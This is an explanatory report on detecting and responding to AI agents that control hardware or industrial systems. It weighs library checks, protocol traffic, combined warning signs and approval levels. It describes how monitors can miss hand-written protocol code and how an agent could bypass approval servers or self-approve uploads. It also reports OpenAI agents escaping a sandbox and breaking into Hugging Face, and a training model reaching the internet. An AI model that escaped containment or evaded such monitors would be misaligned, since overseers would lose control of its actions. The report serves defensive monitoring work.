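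The published account describes no industrial protocol library in this attempt, and guessing passwords on a web page doesn't require one. The modules that Dragos lists are all for ordinary computer networks, so a check for pymodbus or python-snap7 would probably have found nothing. It might still have found nothing if the intruder had guessed a correct password, because the gateway already had the software to communicate with the plant. It isn't clear how much of the plant the intruder could then have controlled.

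Other signs were much stronger. Claude looked up the manual for an industrial product, a single server received a long run of failed logins, and Claude had classified that server as critical infrastructure. A monitor that compared the session with the intruder's request would have had less evidence, because the request didn't mention industrial equipment.

Some caution about Dragos's account is reasonable, because the company sells monitoring for industrial networks and recommends more of it in response to the case. SC Media also reports that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute have dismissed the reported breach. But Dragos had a commercial reason to exaggerate what the AI could do, and instead wrote that the AI had brought no new capability specific to industrial systems.

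### Industroyer, TRITON and FrostyGoop

Long before AI could help, attackers built tools for industrial equipment, some with existing libraries and some without. Security companies have published detailed analyses of three of these tools.

Industroyer, also called CRASHOVERRIDE, is malware that Dragos links with high confidence to a power cut at a Kyiv substation on 17 December 2016. Cherepanov (2017), in *Win32/Industroyer*, found that it implements four protocols used in power grids. Its developers wrote only what they needed, covering one protocol in part and using a small subset of another. The code for a third may come from an open-source project, judging by a name left inside the file.

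TRITON, also called HatMan, was discovered in August 2017 at a critical infrastructure organisation in the Middle East. It attacked Triconex safety controllers, which use TriStation, a protocol with no public documentation. According to CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), the malware's own Python modules contained a "custom implementation" of TriStation.

SecurityWeek reports that TRITON's developers reverse-engineered a legitimate file to learn how the controllers worked. In Dark Reading's *FireEye Finds New Clues in TRITON/TRISIS Attack*, Reid Wightman of Dragos agrees that they seem to have studied the manufacturer's software. But his team doubts that they obtained the manufacturer's Python library, because the malware handles the protocol oddly.

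FrostyGoop is the clearest case of malware using an existing library. In January 2024, an attack disrupted heating in more than 600 apartment buildings in Ukraine for about two days, in temperatures below freezing. Dragos' *FrostyGoop ICS Malware Impact on OT Systems* (2024) says that the attackers probably used FrostyGoop, and that many copies had the plain file name modbus.exe. *FrostyGoop’s Zoom-In*, from Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, found a "relatively obscure" open-source Modbus library inside it, written in Go. The library's web address appears in only some samples.

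| Malware | Where its protocol code came from | Would a search for library names find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Industroyer | mostly its authors; one part possibly from an open-source project | probably not |
| TRITON | its authors, after studying the manufacturer's software | no |
| FrostyGoop | an existing open-source library in Go | only if the list included that library, and not in every sample |

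Checking for common Python hardware libraries would probably have missed all three. A familiar name isn't reliable evidence either, since CISA warns that TRITON's files might imitate the names of the manufacturer's own software.

Three famous attacks are too few to show how often attackers use libraries. The analysts also examined finished malware, while someone watching an agent write code can see the source, the tests and the failed versions. Still, well before current AI models, two of the three groups could do most or all of their protocol work without a published library. Cherepanov thought it very unlikely that anyone could write and test Industroyer without access to the specialised equipment. The rewrite of python-snap7 by a maintainer without a PLC suggests that lacking equipment is less of an obstacle now.

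### Is hand-written protocol code suspicious?

A reviewer who knows that library checks can miss hardware access might treat hand-written protocol code, which builds a device's messages itself, as a warning sign. Libraries are usually free, well tested and easy to install, so the reviewer might expect an honest developer to use one. The obvious reason to write the code by hand would then seem to be avoiding a check on library names.

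Writing the code by hand does take extra work and risk new bugs. But this argument holds only if harmless projects rarely contain such code, and developers of harmless projects have many reasons to write it.

A microcontroller may have little memory to spare, and most packages on PyPI won't run on one, so its programmer writes code for the two or three messages it needs instead of using a library. Many factory networks have no internet connection, and Codex runs with network access off by default, so an agent in either setting may be unable to install pymodbus. Some licences require anyone who ships the code in a product to publish source code as well, so a company's lawyers may rule a library out. Avoiding a library also avoids the risk that its package is malicious.

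In other cases no library exists. The students in *Serial communication with Python* invent their own one-byte code for switching a light. Owners of old or obscure instruments often have to work out the messages themselves.

Security researchers do the same with equipment that attackers have targeted. The Black Hat conference paper *TRITON* describes buying the parts of a Triconex system, assembling them and reverse-engineering the TriStation protocol to build defensive tools. The researchers' work might have looked a lot like the work of the attackers they were studying to an automatic check.

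Agents may have less reason than people to use a library, which can save a person days of work but may save an agent only a few minutes. Twist and Zhang found that agents seldom add new dependencies to the projects they work on. An agent that writes 20 lines of Modbus code instead of adding a package may simply be keeping the project small.

It is also doubtful that people with something to hide avoid the library. The attackers described by NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA used the ordinary public library for Siemens controllers, which helped their scripts pass as monitoring tools. Custom code might have attracted more attention.

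Nobody seems to have measured how often harmless hardware projects or worrying sessions contain hand-written protocol code. If one in five harmless projects contains it, the sign's likelihood ratio can't be higher than 5, even if every worrying session contains it too. If half of the worrying sessions do, the ratio is 2.5. Worrying sessions are so rare that a flag with that ratio would nearly always be false.

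The inference becomes stronger as a reviewer rules out the harmless explanations. These facts would help most:

- The project already has a suitable library and uses it for every device except one.
- A company rule, not a network fault, has just refused the library, and the agent writes a replacement without telling the user.
- The code's name or description contradicts what it does, as when a "weather logger" sends commands to a pump.
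- The user's instructions or the agent's reasoning mention the check and a wish to avoid it.

The last of these nearly settles whether the agent or its user was avoiding the check, but not why. A robotics engineer who is authorized to move the robot might ask an agent to leave the library out because they are tired of false alarms. That would be a reason to talk to the engineer about the monitoring, and perhaps to fix the rule, but not evidence of an attack.

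Other facts suggest ordinary engineering, such as a request for a program without outside packages, a comment explaining the choice, or the agent asking before it works around a refusal. Researchers could test the argument by giving agents harmless hardware tasks and telling half the agents that a monitor flags hardware libraries. If the warned agents wrote much more protocol code by hand, avoiding the monitor would be part of the reason agents write such code.

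### What the device still requires

Even if code leaves out the hardware library, some program still has to open a port to reach a device over a cable, or make a connection to reach one over a network. An observer in the right place can see a network connection attempt even if it fails. Netresec's *Industroyer2 IEC-104 Analysis* examined network traffic from a later version of the Industroyer malware. The malware tried to reach three private addresses on the port normally used by a power-grid protocol, and nothing answered. Those attempts would have been visible regardless of which code made them.

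A program that doesn't know its target's address has to search for it. One part of Industroyer could try every address on the local network, and TRITON could send out a message to find controllers. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA advise plant owners to watch for one computer trying address after address on port 102. A search on that port doesn't necessarily mean the target is a Siemens controller, because Industroyer also used it to look for substation equipment. Companies run similar searches to list their own devices, so a reviewer should find out whether anyone had scheduled one.

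The message sent to the device must also follow the device's protocol, whether a library or an agent wrote it. Anyone who can record unencrypted traffic and knows the protocol can therefore read the command without seeing the program. When Unit 42 ran two samples of FrostyGoop, ordinary network-analysis software showed each Modbus request and the registers requested. Nozomi Networks' *New TRITON Analysis Tool* (2018) announced a free plug-in that does the same for TriStation.

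Unlike an import, a Modbus message also shows whether it reads or writes a value. Forescout recommends monitoring tools that can parse industrial protocols and raise alerts for unauthorised writes and password guessing. Of these, the password-guessing alert would have fit the Monterrey case, provided that it covered the gateway's web page.

Hand-written code can also cause faults that expose it. In CISA's tests, whenever TRITON tried more than once to write its program to the controller, at least one of the main processors developed a fault. A plant's engineers would have a good chance of noticing such a fault.

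A valid message doesn't show who sent it or whether they had permission. Unit 42 warns that attackers can easily disguise their commands as regular operations. In the 2015 attack in Ukraine, the commands came from the operators' own software, so neither the program nor the messages would have looked unusual. An unauthorized person sent the commands at the wrong time, and network traffic shows only the timing.

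By the time a harmful write is recorded, it is too late to prevent it, but reads may give earlier warning. Unit 42 found a FrostyGoop settings file that surfaced in October 2023, three months before the heating attack. The file contained only read requests, addressed to a heating controller in Romania.

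## Combining signs and responding to a flag

A file of read requests for a heating controller, like the one Unit 42 found, could come from an attacker or a maintenance engineer. To tell which, a reviewer needs to know more, such as who owns the controller and whether anyone asked for the readings. Extra facts help only if they add to what the reviewer already knows, and many hardware signs are the same fact in another form.

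### When likelihood ratios multiply

Under Bayes' rule, a reviewer multiplies the prior odds that a session is worrying by a sign's likelihood ratio. With two signs, the reviewer can multiply by both ratios only if the signs are independent among harmless sessions and among worrying ones, meaning that within each group, sessions with one sign are as likely as those without it to have the other.

Hardware signs are often not independent. The command `pip install esptool` also installs pySerial, which esptool uses to reach the chip. Suppose esptool appears in 4% of worrying sessions and 0.2% of harmless ones, and pySerial in 10% and 0.5%. Each has a likelihood ratio of 20. Multiplying them gives 400, which would turn prior odds of 1 to 100,000 into 1 to 250. But every session that installs esptool this way also has pySerial, whether it is harmless or worrying, so pySerial adds no evidence once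 the reviewer has seen esptool. The correct ratio is 20, which gives odds of 1 to 5,000.

A rule that works for any two signs, A and B, measures the second ratio only among sessions that already show A:

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B among sessions with A

For esptool and pySerial, the last term is 1. Most pairs overlap less. Suppose that importing python-snap7 and connecting to port 102 each have a ratio of 200. People who import the library usually want to connect to a controller, so perhaps 60% of the harmless sessions with the import also make the connection, compared with 90% of the worrying ones. The connection then multiplies the ratio by only 1.5, which gives a combined ratio of 300 instead of 40,000 (200 × 200).

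Multiplying can also make evidence look far too weak. Suppose half of a company's agent sessions are for billing and half are for plant maintenance, and worrying sessions are equally common in both. Pymodbus is imported in 40% of harmless maintenance sessions, 0.01% of harmless billing sessions, and 80% of worrying sessions of either kind. Across the company, the import has a ratio of 4 and a billing task has a ratio of 1, so multiplying gives 4. The true ratio for a billing session that imports pymodbus is 8,000, because harmless billing sessions almost never import it.

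A simple way to avoid counting the same evidence twice is to group signs by their cause and count each group once. For example, a package, its dependencies, its import and the port it opens usually all follow from one decision to use a device. An organisation with enough old logs can do better by counting how often a whole combination of signs appears in harmless sessions, because this doesn't require assuming that the signs are independent.

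### Facts that add something new

The most useful additional evidence comes from outside the agent's code. The assigned task is usually the best source, because somebody wrote it before the agent chose any library. The task can explain a whole group of hardware signs at once, or leave them all unexplained. It is weaker evidence when the user may be lying.

A reviewer can also check who granted access to the device. A user who passes one named board into a container has deliberately made that board available. If the agent edited the container's settings itself, it may have done so without anyone's approval. Existing access, such as membership in the dialout group, shows only that someone once needed a serial port.

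An inventory lists devices with their owners and permitted uses. It can distinguish a test board from a production controller when the code is identical for both. A device missing from the list is harder to interpret because it may be new or belong to an employee.

Whether the action writes to hardware is better evidence of the possible harm than of intent, because engineers write to hardware constantly in ordinary work and an attacker may spend weeks only reading from it.

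An agent's stated purpose is much more informative when it conflicts with the agent's actions than when it fits them. A fitting purpose is weak evidence because an agent can easily produce one and may sincerely hold a mistaken belief. The stated purpose also overlaps with the assigned task, since an agent asked to flash a board will normally say that it is flashing a board. A reviewer should therefore give the stated purpose extra weight only where it departs from the task or from what the agent did.

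### Three sessions

The three sessions in this table are invented.

| Sign | Student's sensor board | Drone developer | Billing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries and tools | PlatformIO, esptool, pySerial | pymavlink | python-snap7 |
| Assigned task | flash a temperature sensor | improve the landing code and test it | find unpaid invoices |
| Who granted access | the student plugged in the board | the developer plugged in the aircraft to copy its logs | nobody |
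| Inventory | none, but the same board as last week | a company aircraft | controllers reserved for plant engineers |
| Does it write? | yes, new firmware | yes, arming and take-off | not so far |
| Stated purpose | flashing the sensor | "continuing the tests" | "checking the database connection" |
| Response | record | require approval | block and investigate |

The student's session has the most hardware signs. Loehr's *I built an MCP server* describes a similar real session with PlatformIO, a toolkit for building and flashing firmware. From a single request, an agent set up a project for an ESP32, built the firmware, flashed it and started reading the board's output. This took about 90 seconds on a clean computer, mostly spent downloading esptool and Espressif's development kit. A monitor that gave one point for each sign would rank such a session above the billing agent's. But the request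 explains every sign, and the worst likely result is a sensor that needs reflashing. The right response is to record the session and leave the student alone. An attempt to burn an eFuse would justify a question, because the student might not know that the change is permanent.

The drone developer's agent has spent two weeks flying a simulated aircraft. Today it changes the connection setting from a local network port to `/dev/ttyACM0` and prepares to arm the motors. Like all simulator clues, the change of address isn't conclusive, but the inventory and the kernel log both identify a real aircraft. The word "test" could cover a real flight, but the developer plugged in the aircraft only to copy its logs and may have it on a desk with the propellers attached. Before arming, the agent should wait for approval of a request that names the aircraft and says that the propellers will turn. The session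 shows no sign of malice and is probably legitimate, but the agent should stop because someone could be injured.

The billing agent hasn't written to any machine, but it is the most worrying of the three. It installed python-snap7 and then searched address after address on port 102. In the earlier example of work that shouldn't involve hardware, 8 of 18 flags were real. Suppose half of the real cases also include such a search, but only one in 20 of the false alarms do. The search multiplies the odds that the session needs attention by 10, from 8:10 to 8:1, which is about an 89% chance.

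An agent might have an innocent reason to install an industrial library, such as reading meters for a utility's billing software. In that case somebody could normally name the meters, and the agent wouldn't need to search for Siemens controllers or describe the search as a database check. The company should cut the session's network access, keep the transcript and ask the plant's engineers to check their controllers. An investigator would then try to find out whether the instruction came from the user, text the agent read along the way, or the agent's own idea of how to finish its task.

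Codex blocks network access by default, which might have stopped the search. OpenAI also offers a network proxy, which is off by default. When the proxy is on, its default settings block private addresses, the kind used inside offices and plants, even if a permitted domain name resolves to one. If the company had turned on network access without the proxy, Codex's network settings would not have restricted the search.

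### Matching the response to the evidence and the harm

A response should depend on two quantities, the chance that something is wrong and the harm if it is. If a check by a person would always catch the problem, the check is worth making when

chance of a problem × cost of the harm > cost of the interruption

Suppose approving a flight takes the drone developer a minute, worth about $1, and a crash would cost $5,000. Approval is then worthwhile if more than one flight in 5,000 would be a mistake, even before counting injuries. For the student, a wrong flash might take ten minutes to undo, so a one-minute check is worthwhile only if more than one flash in ten is wrong.

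| Evidence that something is wrong | Little harm possible | Serious or permanent harm possible |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | record | require approval before the device acts |
| Moderate | ask for the purpose | hold the command and ask the user for the purpose |
| Strong | block, then ask | block and investigate |

Recording takes none of the user's time, but it can't prevent anything. Asking the agent about its purpose is suitable only when little is at stake, because its answer is weak evidence. An approval request should show the target and the physical effect, since a person can't determine either from `python land.py` alone. Blocking has to happen before the action starts. This applies to more than flashing firmware, since cutting off an aircraft in the air can be worse than letting it land.

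OpenAI already uses a graded system for Codex, though it wasn't designed for physical machinery. If a user turns on automatic review, a second agent examines approval requests that would otherwise go to the user. Actions of low or medium risk can proceed if the policy allows them, high-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer refuses critical ones. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. The listed risks are data theft, probing for passwords, lasting damage to security, and destructive actions. A command to start a pump doesn't clearly fit any of these, so a company with machinery would have to add its own rules. The reviewer also examines only actions that already need approval, so it would never see a servo command from an agent with unrestricted access.

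Staff can't read every alert. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026), AI systems sort almost all of OpenAI's security alerts before an analyst sees them. OpenAI is connecting some alerts to limited automatic responses while leaving high-impact decisions to people. For hardware, pausing an unapproved write is a good candidate for an automatic response if the machine is safe while it waits.

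### PlatformIO's approval levels

Loehr's tool server, platformio-mcp, applies this kind of grading to firmware. The project's README, reproduced on Socket's *platformio-mcp*, describes three possible decisions for each action: allow it, deny it, or require approval. Risky operations such as uploading firmware or resetting a board need explicit approval, and the server can keep an audit log of all actions. The README doesn't name any policy levels, but Vaughan lists four:

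- `read_only` lets the agent inspect and build.
- `build_only` lets it compile firmware but not flash it.
- `flash_requires_approval` makes it wait for a person before each upload.
- `lab_admin` gives it full access without supervision.

As described, the two lowest levels barely differ, because both allow building but not flashing. The important step is from `build_only` to `flash_requires_approval`, where a mistake can first reach a board. `lab_admin` suits a test bench where an agent flashes one cheap board dozens of times. After the first run, Loehr's flashes took less than ten seconds, so waiting for a person to approve each one could easily take longer than the work.

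In Vaughan's example, one level applies to the whole server, so an owner with a test board and a production board would have to choose the stricter level for both or set up two servers.

The approval step also covers only actions that go through the server. Vaughan's suggested Codex settings for embedded work turn the sandbox off, so the agent could bypass the server by running esptool directly. One of his two suggested profiles still has Codex ask before running commands, but the other is for unattended work. The README gives a command for granting requests, `npx platformio-mcp approve`. An agent with an unrestricted shell might be able to run it, so an owner should test whether the agent can approve its own upload.

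Some servers rely on the agent's software to ask for approval. Docs.rs' *gallo-mcp 0.1.0* documents a server for a small interface board. The server labels tools "destructive" if they can write to connected devices or change the board's pins, but it does not hold calls to them for approval. Codex should always ask before running these tools, because OpenAI requires approval for any tool with that label, but other software may not ask. This safeguard also depends on the server's author labelling each tool correctly.

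Remembered approvals can let later actions through without review. Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) describes an "Allow and remember" option that Codex offers for some connected apps. It skips later prompts in the same session for the same server, connector and tool. The stored approval doesn't include the tool's target, so if a flashing tool worked this way, approving an upload to the test board could also approve one to the production board.

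### Anthropic's rules for physical actions

The most specific published rules from an AI developer are in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* gives 12 November 2026 as the date the current version took effect. Its section on high-risk physical actions applies when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and can do any of the following:

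- move through space where people may be present
- apply enough force to injure someone
- control hazardous energy or materials
- act on a person's body
- control safety systems, such as alarms and emergency shutoffs
- run industrial processes where a fault could hurt workers or the public

For these uses, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic fails. The equipment or a separate controller, rather than the model, must enforce any operating limits, such as those on speed, force or temperature.

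These rules depend on what a machine can do, which imports don't reliably show. They would cover the drone if it flew without approval, but probably not the student's sensor, which can't hurt anyone. The policy exempts equipment that only measures, household devices that could at worst cause inconvenience, and code that a qualified person reviews before it runs. The last exemption gives developers a good reason to add a review before running a program on a machine. A project like Bercik's overnight run would need someone able to watch and stop the arm if the arm were strong enough to injure a person nearby.

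The billing agent would fall under stricter rules. Anthropic bans unauthorised access to computer systems and any help with disrupting critical infrastructure, and its guidance on agents repeats both bans.

Anthropic monitors use of its products and can warn, limit or suspend users who break the policy. It could see a drone program in a transcript but would have trouble telling whether a qualified person was standing beside the drone, and the policy doesn't explain how it would check. For the Model Hardware Standard, Anthropic says it is developing a "physical safety roadmap" to improve enforcement against misuse. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) notes that the announcement doesn't detail how the standard will authenticate agents or limit permissions by role. A company would need both authentication and role-based permissions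 to enforce such rules on its own equipment.

### Watching, restricting and asking for purposes

An organisation can watch what agents write and run, control which devices they can reach, or require people to declare what each project is for. Each approach has a different drawback.

| Approach | What it misses | Interrupted work | Intrusion on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching code and tool calls | device access through web pages or other computers; commands sent before anyone reacts | little, unless flags pause the agent | high, because monitors read code and conversations that are mostly harmless |
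| Controlling device access | misuse of a device the owner has granted | frequent in hardware work | low, because the owner needs a list of devices but not the code |
| Requiring declared purposes | lies, vague answers and steps nobody foresaw | some at the start, and more whenever plans change | moderate, because it creates a record of what people are building |

The best evidence for monitoring comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, a group of its agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team in the replay about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The system first uses probes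 to check the model's internal activity, then other models review the model's reasoning and tool use, and finally investigating agents read the whole transcript and decide whether to call a person. A replay is an easier test than a live incident because OpenAI already knew what had happened before it built the expanded system.

In a live case in September, a model in training reached the internet. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. OpenAI also found similar cases whose severity its monitors had underrated. Some alerts had classed an attempt as a failure because the agent didn't get the information it requested, even though its requests had gone out. A hardware monitor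 could make the same mistake with a machine that carries out a command without replying. A long delay in stopping the agent would also matter more with hardware, given how quickly Opus 4.7 got a robot dog under control.

Restricting access works without any judgement about intent. If the billing agent can't reach the plant's network, it makes no difference whether it uses python-snap7 or writes the protocol by hand, or whether it believes the controllers are simulated. This is probably the best default wherever agents have no reason to use hardware. It is much less useful to a robotics team, whose agents need the machines. Frequent interruptions also encourage people to remove the restriction, as Vaughan's unsandboxed settings show. Restrictions can also fail. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes from the Hugging Face break-in that the company should not rely on sandboxing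 alone, and says it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. After the September case, OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which should be enough.

Declared purposes are useful because they supply the fact that code most often lacks. The use of python-snap7 doesn't show whether a session is authorised, but a monitor can detect that a project registered as billing has started looking for controllers. A declaration also gives an honest user a quick way to clear a flag. It does little against someone like the reporter who described an attack drone as research. If every small project needs a form, people will soon write "testing" on every form.

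Asking people to declare a purpose once for each device would interrupt them less than asking in every session. The drone developer might grant access to one aircraft, for reading logs, until five o'clock. An attempt to arm the motors would then fail without anyone judging the agent's intentions. Ordinary device permissions can't enforce this limit, because a program needs to write to the aircraft's serial port even to request a log. A filter between the agent and the aircraft would have to decode each MAVLink message and pass on only the requests for logs.
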